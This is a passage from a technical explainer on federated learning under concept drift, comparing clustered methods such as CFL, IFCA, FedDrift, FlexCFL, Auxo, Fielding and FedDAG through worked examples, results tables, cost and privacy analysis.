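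Picking the lowest loss works if a reasonably good model already exists for every concept. Jothimurugesan and colleagues point out that this is the case late in a staggered drift, when some clients have already trained a model for the new concept and the rest only have to find it. The difficult part is creating that model.

### Splitting groups by the direction of updates

*Clustered Federated Learning* (Sattler, Müller and Samek, 2019) presents an algorithm, usually called CFL, that starts with one group of clients and splits it when their updates move the model in different directions. CFL doesn't require the number of groups in advance.

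In the two-client example, federated averaging settles at a weight of 3, where A still pulls the weight down towards 2 and B pulls it up towards 6. B's pull is three times as strong, but A has three times as much data, so the weighted average of the two updates is zero. If both clients had the same best weight, each client's update would have shrunk to zero as well. The server therefore considers a split when the average update is small but at least one client's update is still large.

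To decide who goes where, the server computes the cosine similarity between the updates of each pair of clients:

α_ij = ⟨Δw_i, Δw_j⟩ / (‖Δw_i‖ · ‖Δw_j‖),

where Δw_i is the change that client i made to the weights in local training. The similarity is 1 when two updates point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. With two conflicting concepts and unlimited data, it is exactly 1 for clients with the same concept and −1 for the rest. The server divides the group so that the highest similarity between any two clients on opposite sides is as low as possible. Each half then trains its own model, and the server repeats the check on each.

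Sattler and colleagues tested this with 20 clients in four groups, each group with a different pair of labels swapped. On MNIST, 20 images per client were enough for a correct first split, one where no concept ended up on both sides. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, clients needed about 500. In a related test with more data per client, about ten rounds of training were enough on both datasets.

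CFL also leaves clients together if one model can serve them all. In another experiment, one client had only the digits 0 to 4 and the other only 5 to 9. Both clients' updates shrank towards zero during training, so they did not meet the criterion for a split. When the clients had swapped labels, the longest update stayed large.

CFL handles drift poorly because it can split groups but can't merge them or move a client from one to another. Jothimurugesan and colleagues tested a version that trained only on the newest time step. On SINE, where the second concept reverses every label, it correctly separated the first clients to drift. When more clients reached the second concept at the next step, it split them off into another new group, although a model for that concept already existed. Such splits spread the data for one concept over several models, and each one reduces the benefit of training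 together.

The settings may explain part of this. CFL can reject a split if the two sides are too similar, but the threshold in this test allowed any split in which the most similar clients on opposite sides had a cosine similarity below 0.98. A stricter threshold would have produced fewer groups, but CFL still could not have moved a client to an existing group.

Sattler and colleagues also place clients that arrive late. The server keeps a tree of all past splits, with the client updates from just before each one. A new client trains briefly at each split and follows the branch whose stored updates are most like its own. A drifted client could re-enter the tree in the same way, but this would help only if the tree already had a group for the client's new concept. The stored updates might also come from clients whose data has since changed.

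### Creating a group when no model fits

Jothimurugesan and colleagues combine IFCA's choice of model with a drift test in FedDrift-Eager, the simpler of their two methods. All clients start in one group. At each later time step:

1. The server sends every model to every client.
2. Each client c computes the loss ℓ_c,m(t) of every model m on its newly arrived labelled data.
3. The client reports a new concept if min_m ℓ_c,m(t) > min_m ℓ_c,m(t−1) + δ.
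4. A client that has not reported one joins the group whose model has the lowest loss.
5. The clients that have reported one form a single new group with a new model.
6. Each group trains its model by federated averaging for the rest of the time step.

The test in the third step considers only a client's lowest loss across all models, so it distinguishes a concept that is new to the whole system from one that is new only to that client. Suppose that after a drift, a client's loss rises from 0.05 to 0.58 on model A and falls from 0.60 to 0.07 on model B. Its data has changed, but its lowest loss has risen by only 0.02, so with δ = 0.04 it reports nothing and joins group B. If its loss on B had fallen only to 0.30, its lowest loss would have risen by 0.25, and the client would have helped to start a new group.

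Comparing losses also helps a client whose drift the test has missed. The client picks the model with the lowest loss at every time step, so it can leave its old group as soon as another client has trained a model for the new concept.

The fifth step is the weak point because it assumes that only one new concept appears at a time. In the four-concept version of MNIST, the first concept uses the original labels, and each of the other three swaps one pair of labels (1 and 2, 3 and 4, or 5 and 6). Two of the new concepts appear at different clients in the same time step. Each changes the labels of about 20% of the images, so the two differ from each other on about 40%. By the earlier rule for shared models, one model trained on equal amounts of both can reach at most 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 80% accuracy. The old model already reaches about 80% on each, so the new group gains almost nothing.

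### Isolating drifted clients and merging their groups

FedDrift, the general method, puts each client that reports a new concept in its own group, without assuming which drifted clients belong together. The client trains a new model alone for the rest of the time step. At the next time step, the server adds this local model to the shared set, where any client can choose it. By then, clients may have created several models for the same concept, so the server tries to merge groups.

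To do so it needs to know how well each group's model works on the other groups' data. Let L_ij be the loss of model i on a sample of the data that belongs to group j. The clients of group j compute this loss themselves and report it, so the data stays with them. The server then calculates a distance between the groups:

D(i, j) = max(L_ij − L_ii, L_ji − L_jj, 0).

The first difference is model i's extra loss on group j's data compared with group i's, and the second is model j's extra loss on group i's data compared with group j's. Taking the larger one means two groups count as close only if each model works nearly as well on the other group's data as on its own.

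For example, suppose that model 1 belongs to an old concept, and that two clients have just trained models 2 and 3, both for the same new concept. The clients report these losses:

| | Group 1's data | Group 2's data | Group 3's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Model 2 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Model 3 | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.07 |

The distance between groups 2 and 3 is max(0.11 − 0.06, 0.12 − 0.07, 0) = 0.05. The old group is 0.19 from group 2 and 0.20 from group 3. The server merges groups only while the smallest distance is below δ, the same threshold clients use to detect drift. With δ = 0.04, all three groups stay separate for now.

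During the next time step, both new models train on more data. Suppose L22 falls to 0.05, L23 to 0.08, L33 to 0.06 and L32 to 0.08. The distance is now max(0.03, 0.02, 0) = 0.03, and the server merges the two groups. FedDrift checks for merges at every time step, not just once after a new model appears, because merges can be delayed like this.

Apart from sampling noise, the initial distance of 0.05 arises because group 2 computes L22 on data that model 2 has trained on, which makes this loss too low. Groups 2 and 3 draw their data from the same distribution, so model 2's loss on group 3's data should, on average, equal its loss on fresh data from group 2. The bias shrinks as the groups collect more data. Jothimurugesan and colleagues mention it but don't correct for it. A system could do so by holding back some examples in each group and computing L_ii on those. Models of the same concept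 could then merge sooner, but they would have slightly less training data.

To merge two groups, the server averages their models, weighting each by its group's number of examples. If group 2 has 1,000 examples and group 3 has 3,000, the merged weights are 0.25 · w_2 + 0.75 · w_3. The merged group includes the data and clients of both.

The experiment by McMahan and colleagues showed that averaging networks works much better when they start from the same weights. Every new model in the FedDrift experiments started from the same initial weights, which probably helped the merged models work, and anyone who implements the method should do the same. IFCA's models must start from different weights, because clients can't choose between identical models by comparing losses.

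After a merge, the server sets the new group's distance to any other group to the larger of the two old distances. This prevents chains of merges. Suppose groups A and B are 0.03 apart, B and C are also 0.03 apart, but A and C are 0.06 apart. Once A and B merge, their distance to C is 0.06, so the server keeps C separate. The protection lasts only for that time step, because the clients measure the merged model's losses afresh at the next one.

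Merging also corrects the effects of false alarms. In one run on SINE, with δ set very low at 0.01, three clients reported drift although nothing had changed. FedDrift created three surplus models and merged them all back into the original within two time steps. FedDrift-Eager kept its surplus model. When two more false alarms coincided with two real drifts, it put all four clients in one new group, so the new model trained on a mixture of two concepts.

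### Results on artificial drifts

Jothimurugesan and colleagues tested the methods with ten clients over ten time steps, and each client received 500 examples per step. They trained small neural networks with one hidden layer and scored each model on the next step's data. The table gives average accuracy in per cent over five runs, excluding steps at which a drift occurs. The number after each dataset's name is its number of concepts. IFCA, CFL and the single model trained only on the newest time step, and IFCA was given the number of concepts in advance.

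| Dataset | Single model | IFCA | CFL | FedDrift-Eager | FedDrift | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SINE-2 | 86.3 | 98.5 | 96.9 | 97.5 | 97.4 | 98.5 |
| CIRCLE-2 | 93.7 | 94.3 | 96.0 | 97.8 | 97.8 | 97.8 |
| SEA-2 | 87.9 | 88.0 | 87.8 | 87.5 | 87.3 | 87.8 |
| MNIST-2 | 92.3 | 91.8 | 90.7 | 95.5 | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| SEA-4 | 85.7 | 86.2 | 86.1 | 87.6 | 88.1 | 88.8 |
| MNIST-4 | 81.4 | 81.3 | 80.5 | 90.7 | 93.8 | 94.3 |

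FedDrift and FedDrift-Eager perform almost equally with two concepts, because only one new concept appears. They differ more on MNIST-4, where FedDrift reached 93.80% and FedDrift-Eager 90.69%. A single model that kept training on all data without responding to drift reached 82.95%, slightly more than the single model in the table.

One run on MNIST-4 shows how FedDrift arrived at one model per concept. At the third time step, the five clients that detected their drift each started a model, which made six models for three concepts. At the fourth step, the server merged the three models of one new concept. The clients with the other new concept all chose the same one of that concept's two models, and a client that had encountered the fourth concept started a new model. At the fifth step, the server merged the last two models that shared a concept, and from then on each concept had exactly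 one model.

FedDrift-Eager's early mistake lasted longer. Clients with one of the two new concepts eventually moved from the shared model to their own, but the data they had already contributed stayed in the old groups' training set.

The success on MNIST-4 also held when Jothimurugesan and colleagues instead let each client switch at random among the four concepts every two time steps. FedDrift reached 94.1%, compared with 95.0% for the oracle. FedDrift-Eager reached 89.9%, and IFCA with a window, the best of the other methods, reached 85.9%.

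IFCA matched or beat FedDrift on SINE-2 and SEA-2, but for different reasons. On SEA-2 it never used more than one model, so its 88.0% is the accuracy of a single model trained on recent data, and its lead over FedDrift is within the variation between runs. On SINE-2, IFCA found the two groups in every run. It had a second, untrained model available from the start, and drifted clients are most likely to choose such a model when all labels are reversed, because the old model misclassifies almost every new example while an untrained one gets about half right by chance.

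The same rule fails on MNIST-2. After the swap, the old model still classifies most digits correctly, while an untrained model gets only one in ten right. The drifted clients therefore stay with the old model, and IFCA never used its second model. CIRCLE-2 is an intermediate case. The old model mislabels roughly 27% of the points after the drift. An untrained model mislabels only 20% if it happens to put every point outside the circle, but one with other random weights may do far worse. IFCA with a window found the right groups in one of five runs, and two other versions of IFCA did so in two of five. This dependence on initial weights makes IFCA hard to rely on for reacting to drift.

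These experiments suit FedDrift in one respect, because clients with the same concept are more alike than real clients usually are. They all receive equal amounts of data from the same distribution, so their models become interchangeable after enough training.

### Results on satellite images

FMoW, the collection of satellite images with five regions as clients, is a harder test. Each region contributed up to 1,000 images at each of nine time steps. FedDrift reached 64.8% accuracy and FedDrift-Eager 61.8%, while the best single-model method, trained on the two newest time steps, reached 59.4%. IFCA with a window reached only 49.4%, but it started from random weights, while most of the other methods, including FedDrift, started from a network already trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about IFCA's way of grouping clients.

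FedDrift's groups changed in a plausible way. When the mix of buildings in Africa shifted in 2014, FedDrift moved Africa to the model that Oceania had been training. Africa kept that model in 2015 and got its own for 2016 and 2017. FedDrift also detected drift in Europe and the Americas in 2015 and gave each a new model. FedDrift-Eager adapted to the change in Africa too, but handled the simultaneous drifts in Europe and the Americas less well.

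For this dataset, FedDrift began with a separate model for each region. Starting with one shared model gave 64.5%, so starting with separate models explains little of the gain. It is less clear how much came from regrouping over time, because none of the compared methods gave each region its own fixed model. Such a model might have captured part of the benefit without drift detection.

### The cost of sharing every model

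In FedDrift, every client scores every model, so with M models and P clients the server sends M × P models once per time step. In the rounds that follow, each client exchanges only the models that its data helps to train. On MNIST-4, FedDrift and its variants sent two to three times as many models as a single-model system. AUE, an ensemble method in which every client trains all five models in every round, sent five times as many.

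The server also has to collect M² losses to compare the groups. This is trivial for six models, but every alarm, including a false one, adds a model. With 10,000 clients and a false-alarm rate of 0.2%, about 20 unnecessary models would appear at every time step. If each takes up 100 MB, every client would have to download an extra 2 GB and return its losses before the server could merge any of them.

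FedDrift-C, a variant of FedDrift, limits the number of models. When several clients detect drift in the same time step, the server adds the local model of only one of them, chosen at random, to the shared set. The others keep training local models until the next time step, when they can join the new group if its model fits their data, or report drift again. On MNIST-4, FedDrift created seven models in total, while FedDrift-C never had more than four. FedDrift-C's accuracy was 92.9%, about 0.9 points lower than FedDrift's.

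FedDrift-C lost more accuracy on FMoW, where it reached 61.9%, 3 points below FedDrift. This erased more than half of FedDrift's lead over the best single-model method. Adding one model at a time delays learning whenever several clients drift to different concepts at once, as Europe and the Americas did in 2015. This delay is probably less of a problem when many clients are likely to follow the same few trends than when clients change independently.

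Sharing local models also weakens privacy. In ordinary federated averaging, a client receives only models that average the work of many others. In FedDrift, every client receives the model that a newly drifted client has trained alone. Sattler and colleagues note that the last layer of a network typically carries information about how often each label appeared in the training data, and that attackers have inferred inputs from weight updates. If one hospital revises a diagnosis before the others, they could learn from its model how common the condition is among its patients.

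Sattler and colleagues suggest that clients scramble their updates in a way known only to the clients, which hides the updates' meaning from the server but leaves their cosine similarities unchanged. This doesn't help with FedDrift, because other clients need a working copy of the model to compute its loss. Jothimurugesan and colleagues suggest adding noise to the models but leave this to future work. The noise would raise the models' losses, so clients would be slower to choose a local model, and it would be slower to merge with others. FedDrift-C exposes fewer clients, but still exposes one at every time step in which any client reports drift.

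### When clients with one labelling rule have uneven data

FedDrift can fail to merge models that follow the same labelling rule, because the distance between them also depends on how common each class is in their clients' data. Suppose two hospitals adopt the same new rule for distinguishing diseases X and Y. At the first, 95% of the patients have X, and at the second, 95% have Y. Each hospital's model misclassifies 2% of the cases of its common disease and 30% of the cases of its rare one. The first model's error rate is 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.034 on its own hospital's data and 0.05 × 0.02 + 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.286 on the other's. The distance is the difference, about 0.25, which is six times a threshold of 0.04, so FedDrift keeps the models separate.

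More training on the same kind of data may not close the gap, since each hospital still sees few patients with its rare disease. Computing L_ii on held-out examples wouldn't help either, because they would have the same uneven mix. Yet these two hospitals have the most to gain from a shared model, as each has plenty of the data that the other lacks. Raising δ to 0.3 would let FedDrift merge them, but it would also merge groups whose labels conflict, such as the original and swapped digits in MNIST.

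Whether this is an error depends on how a concept is defined. If a concept is a joint distribution P(x, y), the hospitals have two concepts and FedDrift should keep them apart. If only P(y given x) matters, they have one. CFL handles this case differently, as the test with the digits 0 to 4 and 5 to 9 showed, because it checks whether clients' updates still conflict after joint training, whereas FedDrift checks whether models perform badly outside their own group.

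Separate models can still do well when only the labels' frequencies differ. In another experiment by Jothimurugesan and colleagues, each of four concepts contained only two digits, such as 0 and 1 or 2 and 3. FedDrift reached 99.6% accuracy, while Adaptive-FedAvg, a single-model method that adjusts its learning rate, reached 96.7%. Each FedDrift model only had to tell two digits apart, and the clients had enough examples for that. Adaptive-FedAvg scores higher when the steps at which drift occurs are included, because a model that has seen only 0 and 1 can't recognize 2 and 3 when a client suddenly receives them.

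*Classifier Clustering and Feature Alignment for Federated Learning under Distributed Concept Drift* introduces FedCCFA, which avoids having to choose between one shared model and completely separate ones. It groups only the classifiers, the parts of the networks that turn features into labels, and groups them separately for each class. Two clients can then share what they have learned about one digit even if they label another differently. In MNIST-4, for instance, a client that swaps the labels 1 and 2 and a client that swaps 3 and 4 still label the other six digits the same way. FedDrift does not use this overlap once it has put the two clients in different groups.

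## Regrouping thousands of clients: whom to move and when to start afresh

FedDrift has every client score every model, which is practical for ten clients but not for thousands of phones. *Auxo* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2022) estimates that only about 5% of clients are available at any one time in a large deployment, and the server usually picks just some of these to train. But every client uses one of the models and may have drifted. The server can move drifted clients one at a time, regroup only the clients that happen to be training, or regroup everyone.

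Li and colleagues compared these policies on FMoW, with 302 clients, while developing Fielding. A new day's images arrived every two rounds, and clients kept the images from the last 100 rounds. To measure how well a grouping fitted the data, they used each client's label histogram, which lists the share of its examples in each class. The L1 distance between two histograms p and q is

d(p, q) = Σ_i |p_i − q_i|.

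The distance between two clients is 0 if their histograms are identical and 2 if they have no class in common. The spread of a grouping is the average distance between a client and the other members of its group.

Grouping clients by their histograms reduced the spread at first, but when the groups stayed fixed, it rose almost to that of the whole population by round 322. Outdated groups can be worse than no groups. Suppose two clients have only images of homes and two have only images of churches, so each pair forms a group with a spread of 0. If one client in each pair switches to the other class, every client differs completely from its partner, and the spread rises to 2. If all four clients were in one group, the spread would be 4/3, because each client would match one of the other three.

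### Moving drifted clients one at a time

Duan, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Flexible Clustered Federated Learning for Client-Level Data Distribution Shift*, present FlexCFL, which keeps the number of groups fixed and moves only clients that have drifted:

1. The server sends the same initial model to a random sample of clients. They train it briefly and return their updates.
2. The server finds the m main directions among these updates, describes each client by its similarity to those directions, and sorts the clients into m groups. It stores each group's average update.
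3. Every other client trains the initial model briefly and joins the group whose stored update has the highest cosine similarity to its own.
4. Before each round, clients check whether their data has changed. A client that finds a change in about 20% of its data repeats the third step.

Clients keep a copy of the initial model and of each group's starting point, so a drifted client can choose its new group without downloading all the current models. However, it has to join one of the m groups even if none fits. For example, if two groups have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), a client with the update (−1, −0.2) has cosine similarities of −0.98 and −0.20 to them. It joins the second group even though its update points away from both.

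Li and colleagues tested the general policy on FMoW by moving drifted clients individually among groups based on label histograms. A large drift between rounds 600 and 730 increased the spread. Between rounds 740 and 1340, individual moves did not repair the groups, and the spread was higher than with no groups. They attribute this to the groups' average gradients or weights, which shift once many clients have moved. That explanation doesn't quite fit FlexCFL as Duan and colleagues describe it, because its stored directions never change. A more likely weakness is that these directions, set at the start of training, may no longer match any of the clients' current data.

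### Regrouping only the clients that train

Auxo groups clients using the updates that participants already send to the server during training, so it requires no extra computation from them. It starts with one group and splits it as differences emerge. After each round, every participant receives feedback on how well it fits its group, which it stores and uses to request a group the next time it is available. Li and colleagues describe FedAC as similar, except that it compares model parameters instead of gradients.

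The drawback is that the server gets no new information about a client until that client trains again. If the server picks 100 of 5,000 clients at random in each round, a client waits 50 rounds on average. About 36% of clients still haven't trained after 50 rounds, and 13% after 100. In the meantime, a client whose data has drifted keeps predicting with its old group's model.

On FMoW, regrouping all drifted clients gave 1.5 to 4 percentage points more accuracy in most rounds than regrouping only those selected for training. The server selected about 50 of the 302 clients per round, so with random selection roughly 70% would not train between one day's images and the next, which would delay their regrouping if only selected clients could be moved. *FedCM* moves clients whose updates depart from the main direction of their group, and it would have the same delay if only selected clients sent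 updates.

### Regrouping everyone

Regrouping all clients after every drift produced the lowest spread on FMoW, but accuracy was unstable and sometimes 5 points lower than with Fielding's more selective approach. One reason is that k-means, the standard algorithm for dividing points into k groups around k centres, starts from random centres, so it may divide nearly the same clients quite differently after a minor drift.

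Each new group also needs a starting model. Fielding, for example, averages the models that the group's members used before. In the earlier example with best weights of 2 and 6, a new group with equal numbers of clients from both old groups would start with a weight of 4, which suits neither set of clients. Further training can specialise the model again, but frequent regrouping leaves little time for it.

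The burden on clients depends on what they have to send. If the server needs a gradient from every client, even those it didn't pick for training have to download a model, train it and send the gradient back. For ResNet-18, a medium-sized image network, Li and colleagues estimated an average of 116.7 seconds per client for the transfers and 50.4 seconds for the computation. A label histogram is only a short list of numbers, so the server can collect one from every client.

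### Fielding: move first, regroup everyone if necessary

Fielding combines individual moves with occasional full regrouping. Each client sends the server its label histogram when it registers, and the server forms the first groups by k-means. It chooses the number of groups with the best silhouette score, which is high when clients are much closer to their own group than to the next nearest. From then on it handles each drift as follows:

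1. A client that detects a change in its data sends a new histogram, whether or not it is due to train.
2. The server moves the client to the group with the nearest centre by L1 distance. It holds the centres still until it has placed all drifted clients, so their order doesn't affect the result.
3. The server computes the distance between every two clients in each group. If none exceeds a threshold h, it keeps the groups.
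4. If any distance exceeds h, the server discards the groups and runs k-means on the latest histograms of all clients. It chooses the number of groups afresh.
5. Each group trains by federated averaging, with a sample of its members in each round.

Suppose there are three classes, and the centres of two groups are (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.6, 0.2). A drifted client reports (0.5, 0.4, 0.1). Its distance is 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.4 from the first centre and 0.6 from the second, so it joins the first group. If that group also contains a client with (0.7, 0.1, 0.2), the two clients are 0.6 apart. With h = 0.4, this one pair is enough to make the server regroup all clients.

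*MSCFL* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also regroups clients only when necessary, but it detects the need by comparing the structures of clients' pruned models. It measures the difference by Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two structures differ.

### How the threshold adapts

The right value of h depends on how much clients differ by nature, so Fielding adjusts it after every drift. If both this drift and the previous one caused a full regrouping, the server multiplies h by m. Otherwise it lowers h by c, but never below c. Li and colleagues set c = 0.1 and m = 2, and h starts at 0.1. The following sequence shows three large drifts and then three small ones:

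| Drift | h before | Largest distance within a group | Full regrouping | h after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.50 | yes | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.50 | yes | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.50 | yes | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.25 | no | 0.3 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.20 | no | 0.2 |
| 6 | 0.2 | 0.15 | no | 0.1 |

The first regrouping doesn't raise h because none came before it. The doubling quickly stops a series of unnecessary regroupings, and the slow decrease makes the server sensitive again.

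A fixed threshold of 0.1 would be far too strict for clients with little data. If two clients draw 500 examples each from the same ten equally common classes, chance alone puts their histograms about 0.15 apart on average. The server also checks every pair, so whether a large group exceeds the threshold depends on its most extreme pair.

The rule can still cause too many regroupings. Suppose clients naturally differ enough that some pair in a group is always 0.35 apart. At h = 0.4 the server keeps the groups and lowers h to 0.3. The next drift causes a full regrouping, and because that regrouping is isolated, h falls again to 0.2. The drift after that causes another regrouping, which doubles h to 0.4, and the cycle repeats. Two out of every three drifts cause a full regrouping, even if each drift is tiny. Li and colleagues point out that h stays within a factor of m of the right value, which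 is also true here. Someone setting up the system might prefer to leave h unchanged after an isolated regrouping.

### What the loss bound assumes

Li and colleagues prove an upper bound on the average excess loss, the amount by which a group's model does worse on its members' data than the best possible model for that group. They make these assumptions:

- Each client's loss is smooth, and its slope is steep wherever the loss is far above its minimum, so training can't get stuck on a plateau.
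- The random error in clients' gradients averages out to zero and has limited variance.
- Clients with similar summaries have similar losses. For any model, the losses of two clients differ by at most κ times the distance between their summaries.
- No single drift moves a client's summary by more than a distance v.
- At every time step, some division into the given number of groups keeps all members of a group within a distance s of each other.

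The bound has two parts. The first, the excess loss from the start of training, shrinks geometrically with the number of rounds. The second doesn't vanish, because it comes from noisy gradients, training on only a sample of each group, and repeated drift and regrouping.

The proof shows that one drift, including any regrouping, adds at most D = 3κ(s + v) to the average excess loss. If training between two drifts multiplies the excess by q, all past drifts together contribute less than D · q / (1 − q). This bound is D if training halves the excess between drifts, and 9D if training reduces it by only a tenth. Frequent drifts leave less time for training between them, so the excess loss can build up even when each drift is small.

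The published theorem uses a different constant, which appears to be wrong. It multiplies D by a factor proportional to the learning rate, so drift would barely affect a model that had barely trained. The formula above follows from the paper's lemma about a single drift.

The proof also covers a simplified system, with a known number of groups, one training step per client in each round, and a relative of k-means called k-center. Where the proof averages old models into new ones, it assumes that the losses are convex, which is not true of neural networks. The bound is therefore more useful for explaining what drives the loss than for predicting the loss of a real network.

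The assumption about similar summaries matters most when choosing what clients send. It holds for label histograms if clients differ only by label shift, because each class then has the same error rate on every client. Two clients' overall error rates therefore differ by at most half the L1 distance between their histograms. No value of κ works if two clients have equal histograms but label the same inputs differently, since the distance is 0 while their losses differ.

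### Results under drift

Li and colleagues tested Fielding on FMoW, two collections of street video (Cityscapes and Waymo Open), and a stream they built from Open Images, a large set of labelled photographs. They used label histograms in all these tests and simulated the speed of real devices. The accuracy gains are in percentage points. The speed-up is measured by the time needed to reach the final accuracy of a single shared model.

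| Dataset | Clients | Gain over a single model | Gain over groups fixed at the start | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMoW | 302 | 6.9 | 4.0 | 1.38× |
| Cityscapes | 217 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 1.44× |
| Waymo Open | 212 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 3.10× |
| Open Images | 5,078 | 26.4 to 31.1 | 24.1 | not stated |

On the two video datasets, groups fixed at the start did no better than a single model, so the whole gain came from regrouping. On FMoW, fixed groups accounted for about 3 points of the 6.9-point gain.

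In their abstract, Li and colleagues describe the gains of 2.4 to 6.9 points and the speed-ups as improvements over earlier grouping methods, but in their experiments they measured both against the single model. The choice of baseline makes little practical difference because, on the three datasets with natural drift, FlexCFL did not improve on the single model and Auxo gained at most 0.9 points.

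When all the FMoW images were available from the start, so that there was no drift, FlexCFL gained 5.6 points over the single model, Auxo 3.9 and Fielding 9.2. This is good evidence that FlexCFL lost its advantage because of drift rather than a general weakness in how it forms groups. It also suggests that part of Fielding's lead comes from grouping by label histograms, which works well for these images even without drift.

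The large gain on Open Images calls for more caution. Li and colleagues randomly divided each client's labels into ten sets and released all the images of one set every 50 rounds. At each drift, the average client's histogram moved by 1.18 out of a possible 2. Histograms directly measure changes in which classes a client has, so the experiment shows that Fielding can handle 5,078 clients under severe label shift, but it doesn't test other kinds of drift.

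Li and colleagues compared Fielding with FedDrift on FMoW with only 50 clients, since FedDrift would have been impractical with more. Fielding's rounds were much shorter, and it reached FedDrift's final accuracy 1.67 times faster. Li and colleagues say that every client trains every model in each round of FedDrift, but the published algorithm doesn't require this. If the comparison used that version, it exaggerated how much training FedDrift needs.

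### Drift that hardly changes the histogram

If a client swaps two labels with shares p_i and p_j, a share p_i + p_j of its examples gets a different label, but its label histogram moves by only 2|p_i − p_j|. If the two classes are equally common, the histogram doesn't move at all. In the MNIST training set, 11.2% of the digits are ones and 9.9% are twos. Swapping them moves the histogram by only about 0.03, yet a model that has learned the old labels gets about 21% of the examples wrong. With 500 examples, chance alone moves the histogram by 0.15, much more than the swap does.

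Some covariate shifts also leave the label histogram unchanged. Ghosh and colleagues' rotated digits have the same label frequencies at every angle, and a street camera may record the same mix of cars and pedestrians in fog as in sunshine. Li and colleagues argue that changes in the inputs often occur with changes in the labels. That is plausible for a car driving from a city into the country, but a designer can't assume it will always happen.

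They also argue that label frequencies change if all clients move to the same new labelling rule while their inputs stay the same. This isn't generally true, since the MNIST swap barely changes the frequencies even if every client makes it. For drifts that leave the histogram unchanged, which they consider rare, they propose that clients watch their loss, send gradients, or describe their inputs separately for each label.

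A rise in a client's loss can reveal drift, but not which group the client should join. Suppose a client's labels for ones and twos are swapped, and the client detects the higher loss and requests a new group. If the server still compares label histograms, the nearest centre will almost certainly be the old group's. Running k-means on all clients wouldn't help either, because the swap doesn't show in the histograms. The server would have to group clients using a different client summary or compare models' losses, as FedDrift does.

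Gradients can distinguish conflicting labels, but using them took 167 seconds per client on FMoW. They are also noisy and change as the model changes. Li and colleagues found that groups based on gradients improved later in training, when the model was more stable. A system that relied on gradients early on could therefore put many clients in the wrong groups.

Describing the inputs per label takes less data than sending a gradient. A client might run its images through a network and average the resulting features for each class. After the swap, its average for "1" would resemble another client's average for "2". With ten classes and 512 features, the description has 5,120 numbers, while a gradient can have millions. The client still needs correct labels for its new data, as it does for an ordinary label histogram.

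### FedDAG: comparing clients class by class

*FEDDAG* (Pramanik, Kantarcioglu and colleagues, 2026) builds client summaries in a similar way. For each class, a client computes a few principal vectors, the main directions in which its inputs of that class vary. The client also trains a model alone for two rounds and sends 1 to 2% of the entries of the resulting update. The server measures the angles between two clients' principal vectors for the same class, combines them with the angle between the clients' updates, and groups clients by the result.

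Pramanik and colleagues tested this on 100 clients whose labelling rules differed from the start. The accuracies below come from the version with one ordinary model per group.

| What the server compared | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates only | 64.5% | 83.9% | 81.2% |
| Inputs per class only | 67.1% | 85.7% | 83.2% |
| Both | 67.8% | 86.0% | 83.7% |

On all three image datasets, per-class descriptions of clients' inputs worked better than updates, and adding updates helped only a little. On CIFAR-10, an earlier method that compares inputs but ignores their labels reached only 59.8%. This supports Li and colleagues' suggestion that clients describe their inputs per label.

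FedDAG also has a procedure for drift that requires most clients only to check their own data for changes. At regular intervals, each client compares its current class histogram with an earlier one. If the histogram has changed enough, the client trains alone for two rounds and sends new principal vectors and a new update. The server then recalculates the similarities and assigns the client to a group, and the client continues from that group's model.

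The weak point is how the method decides which clients have drifted. The principal vectors could reveal swapped labels, but a client recomputes them only after its histogram has changed. In the MNIST example, the client with swapped labels would never reach the comparison that could detect its drift. Using a rise in loss as a second trigger would fix this.

The threshold is also questionable. FedDAG follows Duan and colleagues in setting it to 0.2n/L for n new examples and L classes, which is supposed to correspond to a change in about 20% of the data. It places the classes at the points 0 to L − 1 on a line and measures the Wasserstein distance between the two histograms. With ten classes and 500 examples, the threshold is 10. If the histograms contain shares, the distance can't exceed 9, so no client could reach the threshold. If they contain counts, moving slightly more than ten examples,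 about 2% of the data, to a neighbouring class is enough to exceed it. The distance also depends on the arbitrary order in which the classes are numbered, so replacing shirts with shoes may count for more than replacing shirts with coats. The L1 distance doesn't depend on this order.

Pramanik and colleagues didn't use FedDAG's regrouping under drift in their main experiments. The closest evidence comes from new clients, which go through almost the same procedure as regrouped ones. After 80 clients had trained for 80 rounds, 20 more joined and trained for one further round. These newcomers reached 88.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 84.6% under IFCA. This suggests that FedDAG places a client well once it has sent a new summary, but gives little evidence of how reliably FedDAG detects that a new summary is needed.

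### What a histogram gives away

A label histogram contains no individual examples, but it can reveal how common a disease is among a hospital's patients, as can the local models in FedDrift. Repeated reports also show how that proportion changes. Li and colleagues consider histograms suitable when class frequencies aren't confidential and clients trust the server. They also suggest removing clients' identities, which helps only if nobody can recognise a hospital from its mix of diagnoses.

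If clients don't trust the server, they can add random noise to the histogram before sending it. Local differential privacy guarantees that a client would be almost equally likely to send the same message whatever the protected information was. Smaller values of the parameter ε give more privacy. The amount of noise needed depends on what the client wants to hide.

To hide a single example, the standard method adds noise with an average size of 2/(nε) to each class share, where n is the number of examples. With 500 examples, ten classes and ε = 1, the noise totals about 0.04 across the classes, which hardly affects the grouping. With 50 examples and 62 classes, it totals about 2.5, more than the largest possible distance between two real histograms. Privacy also weakens with each report that includes the same example. Fielding's clients keep data for 100 rounds, so one image may contribute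 to many histograms.

To hide that most of its patients have a certain disease, a hospital has to protect its whole histogram, not just individual examples. Li and colleagues cite a proof that any locally private k-means method has an error of at least about the square root of the number of points, which here are clients. The error is in the total squared distance between clients and their group centres. Ignoring constants, the minimum is about 17 for 302 clients and 71 for 5,078, or 0.058 and 0.014 per client. Strong privacy is therefore more practical with thousands of phones than with a few dozen hospitals.

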